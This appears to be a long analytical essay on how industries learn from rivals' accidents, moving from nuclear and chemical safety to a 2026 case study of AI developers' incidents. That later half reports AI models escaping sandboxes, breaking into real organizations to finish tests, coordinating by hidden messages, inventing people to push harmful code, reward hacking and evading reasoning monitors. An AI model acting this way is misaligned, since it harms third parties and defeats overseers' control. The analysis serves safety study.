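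Peer pressure sometimes failed. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers slept on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled extra visits, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. In 1987, after INPO had pressed the company for more than two years with little success, the regulator, the NRC, shut the plant, which INPO had no power to do. The owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case made INPO's reputation in the industry.

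### Whether INPO made plants safer

Nuclear plants performed much better after INPO's first decade. The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990, 88 percent in 2000 and 91 percent in 2010. High output does not prove that a plant is safe, but frequent breakdowns reduce both output and safety.

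The timing fits several explanations besides INPO. Output improved most in the 1990s, when many states were opening their electricity markets to competition and experienced companies were buying up poorly run plants. A company that sells power at market prices loses money whenever a reactor stops. The reactors were also getting older, and new plants have more undiscovered faults. Davis-Besse was still working up to full power when its valve stuck, and the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months. In October 1979 the United States had 72 operating reactors and had permitted another 92, so much of the fleet in the 1980s was new.

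Regulation also changed, and in 1996 NRC chair Shirley Jackson attributed the industry's improvement to efforts by both the regulator and the industry, including better maintenance and more careful analysis of plants' own incidents. No American utility stayed outside INPO, so researchers have no comparison group and cannot easily separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

INPO's visits also failed to catch serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only an inner lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding back the cooling water. The NRC's inspections had missed the damage too, although the industry had known for years that this acid corrodes steel. Still, the discovery came partly from learning from another plant. Cracks in similar equipment at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had led the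 NRC to ask for inspections in 2001, and Davis-Besse got permission to do its own several weeks late.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticized INPO as not rigorous enough and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. These criticisms are hard to judge because the ratings are secret, so outsiders cannot compare a plant's rating with its later record. However, managers may speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear.

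The evidence that INPO helped is good but not conclusive. INPO made lessons from one plant into requirements at the others, and performance improved greatly as it did so, but no one knows how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

### From Bhopal to Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) gives an estimate of between 3,000 and 10,000 deaths.

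After methyl isocyanate leaked from its plant in Bhopal, Union Carbide stopped making the chemical at Institute, West Virginia, spent about $5 million on improvements there, and restarted production in the spring of 1985. That August, a different toxic mixture, containing a pesticide ingredient called aldicarb oxime, escaped from a tank at the Institute plant and sent about 135 people to hospital. The company had learned from Bhopal, but mostly about methyl isocyanate. The Institute plant had a computer system for predicting where a gas cloud would drift, but nobody had programmed it for aldicarb oxime.

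Chemical executives described their position much as the nuclear utilities had. A vice-president of Dow Chemical said even one with the best record in the world would suffer if another company had an accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

Canadian chemical producers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 as a condition of membership. The American version had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to telling neighbours about hazards. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that it required companies to carry out certain activities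 but not to achieve particular results. One code required continuing reductions in waste, and in principle a company could comply by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. Nobody checked the forms. The association could expel a member for ignoring the code but had not done so by the time of the study, and a member of its board called the approach a velvet glove with no iron fist. The approach was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing each other.

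### What the code changed

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of factories' emissions, for 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. The facility's score was the difference:

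relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than similar ones. Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, but this is a weak test because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They found no sign in either analysis that membership helped.

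The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by directing public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did, which would have made members look dirtier.

Bhopal was an accident, so emissions are also a poor measure of whether companies learned from it. A factory can become much less likely to explode while releasing the same amount of waste every year. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership reduced accidents. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, by the same researchers, found that members' plants did worse on pollution than comparable plants.

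To account for companies choosing whether to join, the accident study used pressure from regulators over pollution, which pushed companies toward membership but should not have affected accidents directly. However, a company under such pressure might also improve its maintenance, in which case the study would overestimate the code's effect. If both results are right, members worked harder to prevent explosions than to reduce routine emissions, perhaps because explosions make the news and cost the company money.

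Barnett and King studied what the code did for the industry's reputation. They took 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, none as extreme as Bhopal, and measured how the share prices of 735 companies moved after accidents at other companies. For each company they added up the abnormal returns over the days after the accident:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

| Period | Typical loss in share price after a rival's accident |
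|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3 percent |
| Between Bhopal and the American code | about 1.1 percent |
| After the code | negligible |

A 1.1 percent loss takes $110 million off the value of a $10 billion company because of an accident at another company's factory. After Bhopal, investors treated an accident at one chemical company as bad news for the others, but they stopped doing so after 1989. Other companies' shares were protected when the company that had the accident belonged to the programme, and members gained no more protection than non-members.

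Investors may have been right to worry less, if members were having fewer and milder accidents. But Barnett and King think communication is the more likely explanation. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, spent millions on advertising and coordinated their response when something went wrong. Other things also changed after 1989, though Barnett and King found no sign that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal over time.

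If the code mainly reassured people, it could have weakened learning. In the model above, a smaller S gives the other companies less reason to put pressure on a careless one. A company also has less reason to investigate an explosion at a rival's plant if its own shares no longer fall as a result.

By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems.

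Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether this helped. They compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, before and after the change:

effect = (change among members) − (change among non-members)

Subtracting the second change removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as better equipment. The effect on accidents was not statistically significant, but serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Certification is also a much weaker check than an INPO inspection. An auditor mainly confirms that a company has a management system and follows it, while INPO's inspectors run similar plants themselves and judge how well the plant they are inspecting is run.

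### Ammonium nitrate

Even a well-enforced code has no effect on companies that never join. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, is fairly stable by itself but can explode when contaminated or when heated by fire in a confined space. It has caused disasters for a century.

| Explosion | Who held the ammonium nitrate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City, Texas, 1947 | A cargo ship in the harbour | about 580 |
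| Toulouse, France, 2001 | A fertilizer factory owned by an oil company's subsidiary | 31 |
| West, Texas, 2013 | A small farm-supply business | 15 |
| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | The port, which was storing an abandoned cargo | more than 200 |

At Texas City, the crew tried to smother a fire in the hold by closing the hatches and letting in steam, which trapped the heat. The blast killed 27 of the city's 28 volunteer firefighters. Safety guidance has long advised keeping ammonium nitrate away from wood and fuel, storing it in buildings that don't burn, and retreating from a large fire instead of fighting it.

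In 2013, 66 years after ammonium nitrate exploded aboard a ship in Texas City, the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, was storing tens of tons of it in wooden bins, inside a wooden building without sprinklers. The building caught fire, and volunteer firefighters responded. The ammonium nitrate then exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of whom were emergency responders.

A business like West Fertilizer can learn about ammonium nitrate explosions only from other companies' accidents. More than 1,300 American sites stored the chemical in large quantities. If one of them explodes every 50 years, each can expect an explosion about once in 65,000 years. But West Fertilizer had a handful of employees and no safety department to read accident reports. Federal regulators had left its type of ammonium nitrate off the lists of chemicals covered by their main accident rules, and the workplace safety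 agency had last inspected the site in 1985. One insurer dropped the company after it failed to follow safety recommendations, but it bought cover from another, whereas a nuclear utility could not have switched insurers so easily.

In 2014 the fertilizer industry responded to the West Fertilizer explosion with ResponsibleAg, a programme of independent audits for dealers. Joining is voluntary, so the dealers most like West Fertilizer may be the last to sign up.

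The other explosions had different causes. The company at Toulouse was large and employed many chemists. French courts eventually accepted that waste containing a chlorine compound had contaminated rejected ammonium nitrate in a warehouse where contractors did much of the work. The company may have known the lesson without the people who handled the material knowing it. In Beirut, customs officials wrote repeatedly to judges over several years, asking permission to dispose of about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. Like the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, they knew of the danger but could not get a decision.

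### What the chemical code lacked

INPO covered every company that ran a nuclear plant, while Responsible Care in 1996 covered only about 160 of the roughly 1,500 companies in the American chemical industry, mostly the larger ones. INPO sent experienced people to inspect each plant. The chemical association relied on forms its members filled in about themselves. A bad INPO rating embarrassed a chief executive in front of 25 other chief executives and raised the plant's insurance premiums. The chemical association did little more than offer help to companies that neglected the code.

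The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could close a plant on safety grounds and was in regular contact with INPO. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, think this threat may have made INPO effective. Chemical companies had regulators too, but none that backed the code with such a threat. Outside certification gave Responsible Care something closer to an inspection but no comparable penalties, which may be why Li and colleagues could not detect a benefit.

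INPO dealt only with safety, while the chemical association also lobbied for its members. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought the oil industry's trade association should not police its own members, because it also lobbied for them and had long opposed stricter safety rules.

The nuclear industry had other advantages that would be harder for chemical companies to copy. Nuclear utilities used a small number of reactor designs, so plants often shared the same faults. Most utilities sold electricity in protected territories and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they worked. Chemical companies make thousands of products by different processes and compete to sell them, so an inspector from another company could be a rival looking at trade secrets.

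## How AI developers responded to each other's incidents in 2026

AI developers compete at least as hard as chemical companies do, but Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI published an account of a serious incident in July 2026.

### From Hugging Face to Anthropic

Before developers release a model, they test how well it can break into computers, so that they know what safeguards it needs. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switch off the model's normal protections against misuse. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sandbox during such a test and reached the internet. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

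Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) traces the trouble back to May, when models that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in a shared software store. In late May an internal team saw some of these messages, along with some forbidden internet access. In early July the models' activity crashed the store. Security staff fixed one weakness, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume, but the leaders of the response did not know about the messages or did not understand their significance. By July 8 the models were back on the internet.

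Similarly, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. A crashed software store doesn't look like the start of a break-in at another company. OpenAI also identified these warnings in hindsight.

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It checked 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three intrusions. It published them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, the test's instructions stated that Claude had no internet access when it did, and Claude broke into a real organization while trying to complete the exercise. The earliest intrusions happened in April. In the most serious one, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows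 of a real company's data. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed anything.

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and the timing makes this plausible. At that point OpenAI had released only preliminary findings. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University asking for far more information so that others could learn from the incident. Anthropic could start without that information because it only had to check its own records for times when its models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. A firm can look for similar events in its own history before anyone has explained the original one.

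Anthropic may also have wanted to find any incidents before somebody else did. Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved, which was embarrassing for OpenAI. A search with that motive is partly a response to the threat of exposure, though it can uncover the same faults.

### The case the first search missed

The July review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records and missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting records for an upcoming review of the incidents by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed tests included a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6.

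Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, which included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That result is only partly reassuring. Anthropic also tested several monitoring systems on the incidents, and one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case because the reasoning led it to classify the whole setting as simulated. A search that uses Claude as the reviewer might make the same mistake. It did find all four known cases, but its designers already knew what those looked like.

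The intrusions went unnoticed for half a year partly because they were so rare. The first review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests, and a random check of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one with an intrusion. Anthropic would probably have kept missing the intrusions if OpenAI's disclosure had not given it a reason to check every run.

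### Whether Anthropic was distancing itself

In its July report, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then called its own incidents "otherwise quite different". It gave four differences:

- Anthropic had found the incidents through its own review.
- Claude had used a connection that was open by mistake, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out.
- The incidents were closer to an operational failure, in which people set up a test badly, than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.
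- Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

On September 9, Anthropic revised its diagnosis and concluded that the models had been misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

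Most of the evidence for the change came from new experiments. The model in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from various points in the original record and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also restarted the newest model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, and it continued the attack most of the time.

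The July comparison has some features of distancing through differencing. How a company discovers an intrusion has no bearing on what caused it. The open connection was a real difference, but it should not have been comforting, because Claude never had to break out of a sealed sandbox and nobody could tell whether it would have. The list also left out an important similarity. At both companies, models attacked real organizations to complete a test, and nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough to stop them.

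Anthropic also had evidence against its diagnosis at the time. Its July report describes one model that continued after recognizing that its target was real. Another wrote early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then talked itself out of the concern. And Anthropic had a commercial reason to blame the test setup rather than its product.

Anthropic stopped its tests and searched its records because of OpenAI's incident, and it published its findings within a week of starting the search. It described them as its current understanding, said the line between the two kinds of failure was not sharp, and included the behaviour that counted against its interpretation. It also promised more training to correct what Mythos 5 had done. By August 31 it was publicly describing two alignment problems. The September correction went against its commercial interest.

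Some of the differences also remain valid. OpenAI's models had worked together in large numbers, while in each of Anthropic's runs one model worked alone. Anthropic also found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done.

Anthropic had already treated OpenAI's incident as relevant, so the July statement was not distancing in Cook and Woods's sense. But it wrongly explained Anthropic's own incidents, in a way that favoured the company. If that explanation had stood, Anthropic would have had good reason to fix its test environments but less reason to change how it trains models. The correction took about six weeks and relied on experiments that required the models' original records, which outsiders did not have in July.

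Anthropic had already abandoned this conclusion when Google reached a similar one about its Gemini model. On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during tests in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider this misalignment and said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had reported that one of its models also stopped, and that this was probably luck. Google may be right about Gemini, but it would need to restart the model many times, as Anthropic did with its own, to show that Gemini stops reliably.

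### One testing firm

All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in tests built by Irregular, a startup that several AI developers pay to evaluate their models. Anthropic told Irregular about the first three on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on August 4. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in thus led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another incident involving OpenAI's models.

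Meta followed on August 5. It attributed the intrusion to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google said nothing publicly for another six weeks. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had told all the relevant developers in late July, and that Google confirmed the incidents in September after the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered them. The newspaper's reporting seems to have prompted Google's disclosure more than other developers' disclosures did.

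| Developer | When the intrusions happened | Who ran or built the test | When the developer disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | OpenAI | July 21 |
| Anthropic | January, and from April on | Irregular | July 30 and September 9 |
| OpenAI (another website) | by late July | Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | by late July | Irregular | August 5 |
| Google | May | Irregular | September 18 |

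OpenAI belongs in both groups. The Hugging Face break-in happened in OpenAI's own test and did not involve Irregular, while the company's other incident had the same source as those at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

The Irregular cases have a common cause, so they are not evidence that four companies failed to learn from one another. Irregular's tests had an internet connection that should have been closed, and the made-up name of one target company turned out to belong to a real website. The intrusions with known dates also happened months before OpenAI's disclosure, so no developer could have used the disclosure to prevent them.

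None of the developers had made sure that the connection was closed. Anthropic acknowledges that either it or Irregular could have caught the problem by checking the connection before the tests or watching the logs during them. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The latent condition was that each side could assume the other had checked the connection.

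Once Irregular knew about the fault, it warned its customers much faster than Babcock & Wilcox had warned the owners of its reactors after Davis-Besse. It was less open with everyone else, and in August would not say whether other clients had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already notified every relevant developer by then, which would have included Google.

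Irregular then published its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which traces the problem to a single test scenario and says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic, however, had described three intrusions in three different scenarios. The computer scientist Alan Woodward, quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that several incidents with the same root cause are still several incidents, and that outsiders could not check anything in the account. Irregular also gave no total, so another testing firm that wanted to know how often such a fault leads to an attack would have learned little beyond the one-in-10,000 upper limit.

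Less is known about other developers. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noted around the end of July that neither xAI nor any Chinese developer had disclosed a similar incident, but cautioned that this did not mean there had been none. A developer that announces nothing may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, or may never have searched. A Chinese model was in the news soon afterwards. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fetched test answers from a public website because its list of permitted sites was too broad, according to ComplexDiscovery, a publication for cybersecurity and legal professionals. This was much milder than breaking into a company.

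### Events after July 21

Only events after OpenAI's disclosure can show whether anyone learned enough to prevent a repeat. The first came within days, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests developers' models. On July 25, AISI began a routine cybersecurity test of several models, including one from Anthropic, even though Anthropic had stopped its own tests two days earlier.

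AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm.

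AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. This access would not have prevented the events at OpenAI, because it removed one of the barriers that OpenAI's models had to overcome. AISI's staff could still reasonably have thought that OpenAI's incident concerned sealed sandboxes and had little to do with a test that was open by design. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

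Four days is very little time to learn from a preliminary account of another organization's incident, though Anthropic took only two days to stop its tests. The AISI case is better evidence that a lesson can fail to reach a tester in time than that the tester rejected it.

It is harder to establish whether incidents were repeated at the developers themselves. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on September 25 OpenAI said its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise, but the next day it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. It is unclear when the interactions happened, so they may have come before July 21. The pause came a month after OpenAI had described its new controls, which suggests that it did not yet think them sufficient. The pause was also a much stronger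 response than rebuilding a software store in July and carrying on.

Other disclosures in September and October concerned events before July 21. Ortutay also reports that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government statistics portal on June 18. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) also lists attempted intrusions at a Canadian government website in May and June, which the research group Transluce could not confidently attribute to OpenAI, and a false tip that a Claude model submitted to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. These events all happened before anyone could have learned from the Hugging Face incident, although their announcement dates make them look like a new wave of failures. Some became public because companies and researchers had started looking.

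It is also too early to conclude much from a lack of new incidents. Anthropic had four incidents in about seven months. At that rate, by the formula used earlier for tsunamis missing from the record, a developer that had learned nothing would still have about a 32 percent chance of having no incidents in two months. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their tests, which would have lowered the number of incidents for a while even if they had learned nothing.

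### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's changes. The company built a system that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asked outside testers who work with less-protected models before release to follow new rules: block internet access by default, check the sandbox before each test, tell the model which targets are off limits, and confirm that the exercise can be solved.

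Anthropic's stronger sandboxes are the best evidence of vicarious learning in this sequence. Claude had not needed to break out of a sandbox in Anthropic's own incidents, so those gave the company little reason to make sandboxes harder to escape, and it credits OpenAI's disclosure for the decision. Most of the other changes could have come from either company's experience. For example, Anthropic's rule that exercises must be solvable could reflect OpenAI's finding that 93 percent of the tasks its models discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. It could also reflect Anthropic's own experience with a model that looked for other targets when it could not reach the intended one.

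OpenAI separated its sandboxes more strictly from the internet and from each other. Before the incident, it had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It now requires these monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who must hear of a warning and who can stop a run, which addresses its failure to connect the warnings in May and July.

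AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring. Irregular says it has added safeguards and expanded its manual reviews, and it promised a paper on good practice. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Irregular says the problem is resolved. The public assurance about the Google and Meta tests therefore comes largely from Irregular, whose tests had gone wrong.

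Outsiders have examined OpenAI's incident more closely than the others. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's account of what the models did. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated why the models behaved as they did and published their own report on August 26. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI without payment and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

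METR also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic agreed to give METR records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. AISI also planned a review by METR. Having METR conduct all three reviews makes the incidents easier to compare, but anything it tends to overlook could be missing from every review.

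These investigations deal mainly with what went wrong, and so far the developers have done most of the testing of their new controls themselves. Anthropic reran a simulated version of its worst incident and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. OpenAI uses its own models to attack its sandboxes and look for weaknesses. An outside team could repeat such tests without knowing in advance which weaknesses the developer had already fixed.

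## Which findings predict what AI developers will do

A finding about how railroads, airlines, mines or banks learn can be used to predict what AI developers will do, as long as the condition behind that finding also holds at AI developers.

| Prediction | Condition | Met in 2026? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe public accidents trigger searches, and near misses do not | Near misses look harmless | Mostly | A developer searches all its records after a rival's minor incident |
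| Searches copy the surface of the rival's accident | Nobody knows the cause when the search begins | Yes | A first search finds faults that look nothing like the rival's |
| Developers close to their own aspiration level look less at others | Developers know what results they expect and how they are doing | Unknown | Developers satisfied with their results study rivals as closely as dissatisfied ones do |
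| Lessons fade as staff and models change | Lessons exist only in people or in a particular model | Partly | Models released in 2029 still pass realistic reruns of the 2026 incidents |
| Without outside recommendations, learning stays partial | No outside body advises every developer | Yes | Developers that get no outside advice correct the same faults as those that do |

Four of these predictions rest on findings that researchers published about other industries before 2026. The exception is the prediction that searches look for an accident's surface features. It rests on a few older cases, such as Union Carbide's concentration on one chemical after Bhopal, and would have been easy to overlook before Anthropic's search. Even the other four could reflect hindsight, because anyone who knows what happened in July 2026 can pick the findings that fit.

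### Near misses before July 2026

AI developers had plenty of warnings before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents (programs that let a model act through tools) clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began the catalogue for a risk report on February and March 2026. In 25 of the cases, the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively. Anthropic had described 21 of the 44 in its own reports on new models. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every one. Even so, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the records from most of its tests until a rival had a serious accident, as one would expect from the airline research on near misses.

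But Anthropic did act on some early warnings of its own. In February, it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks. In April, it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty, and brought those back only after repairs. No public accident had forced it to take either step. A separate security effort that began in April moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but it overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. Near misses can therefore lead a company to repair the system where they occurred, but Anthropic did not look elsewhere until a severe accident at a rival prompted it to.

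The Hugging Face break-in was both severe and public, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered more. It may also have changed how people saw smaller events. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, most of which had caused no known real-world harm. A better test would be whether developers still examine minor incidents this closely after a year without a severe accident.

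### What the searches looked for

When Anthropic began its search, it knew little about why OpenAI's models had behaved as they did, so it looked for the visible result, internet access from a sealed test. Its later, wider search also started by filtering for internet access, which would miss a model that misbehaved without leaving its sandbox, for example by exchanging messages with other agents, as OpenAI's models had.

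Anthropic searched for cases with the same result as OpenAI's accident, whatever the method, and found intrusions through a connection left open by mistake. It would have missed all of them if it had searched only for models that exploited unknown software flaws, as OpenAI's had. A search is less likely to miss incidents if it looks for what happened at the rival without assuming how it happened.

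Anthropic began testing deeper causes within weeks. By the end of August, it had deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on details that OpenAI had published. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models behaved less badly in the same simulations. This suggests that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though it doesn't show that rewarding cheating caused the real incidents. The prediction that organizations search for the surface features of another organization's accident therefore fits Anthropic's first response better than its later ones.

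Copying an obvious remedy is riskier. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the first stage of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because a key they needed had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help on it. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, 39 of 50 stuck agents broke a rule against messaging other agents, although a sentence about scoring in that run may have put more pressure on them. A developer that responded to OpenAI's accident by adding such a rule could easily have thought it had solved the problem.

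### Aspiration levels

Railroads learned least from one another when their own results were close to what they expected. Testing this on AI developers would require a safety measure they all use, as railroads use accidents per mile. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of one test, according to Mills, but in those runs the model could not complete the task without escaping. Another developer's figure from a different test would not be comparable.

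Anthropic's search could count for or against the prediction, depending on how well the company thought it was doing. It had spent the spring tightening its training and security, so it may have thought it was doing well, in which case its quick response to a rival's accident counts against the prediction. But it had started the security work because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences, so it may have felt far short of its aspirations, in which case the response supports the prediction. Developers could make the prediction testable by recording, before the next accident, how many escapes and unauthorized actions they expect in a year.

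Attitudes at OpenAI may be an early sign of how much attention the company will pay to its rivals' accidents. Mills reports that some people there see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe, because controls have improved and the test was unusual. If they are right and OpenAI's results stabilize, the railroad finding implies that the company will pay less attention.

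### How long the lessons last

In other industries, lessons seem to fade within about three to five years. If AI developers are similar, the lessons of July 2026 will fade between 2029 and 2031. Nobody can check this forecast yet.

When people leave an organization, it loses the lessons that only they remember. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study of a national space research centre, reports that failures recurred and that lessons often stayed in individual memory and undocumented conversations.

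Developers also replace their models often. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping a given lesson from the one before. The chance that the lesson survives three years is:

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

If the developer tests every model for the lesson and catches nine out of ten losses before release, the chance rises to 0.99¹², or about 0.89.

Anthropic has added tests based on its incidents to the checks it runs before each release, which should help it retain the lessons for longer. But a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test could keep passing and still repeat the behavior the test was written to catch. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, an AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of being in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while newer Anthropic models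 did so much more often.

### Outside recommendations

Much of what railroads learned from each other's accidents came through outside agencies, but AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found that only 48, about 5 percent, were tagged with a response from a developer or anyone else. The true share is probably higher, because the tags cover only recorded responses.

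METR partly filled this gap in 2026. Its review helped Anthropic before the review began, because Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while collecting records for METR. An outside body could also have warned Google against the diagnosis that Anthropic had already dropped.

Both cases fit the prediction that organizations learn only part of the lesson without outside recommendations. But Anthropic corrected its own diagnosis before METR reported, so a company can sometimes learn more without outside help. METR now wants independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents, according to The Decoder.

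### Incidents repeated at several developers

The simplest way to look for failures to learn is to count similar incidents. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AI Incident Database calls an event a "variant" if its causes and harms resemble those of an earlier one. Rerunning incidents on different models is more informative than counting them, because a count cannot show whether the developer in the later incident could have prevented it by studying the earlier one.

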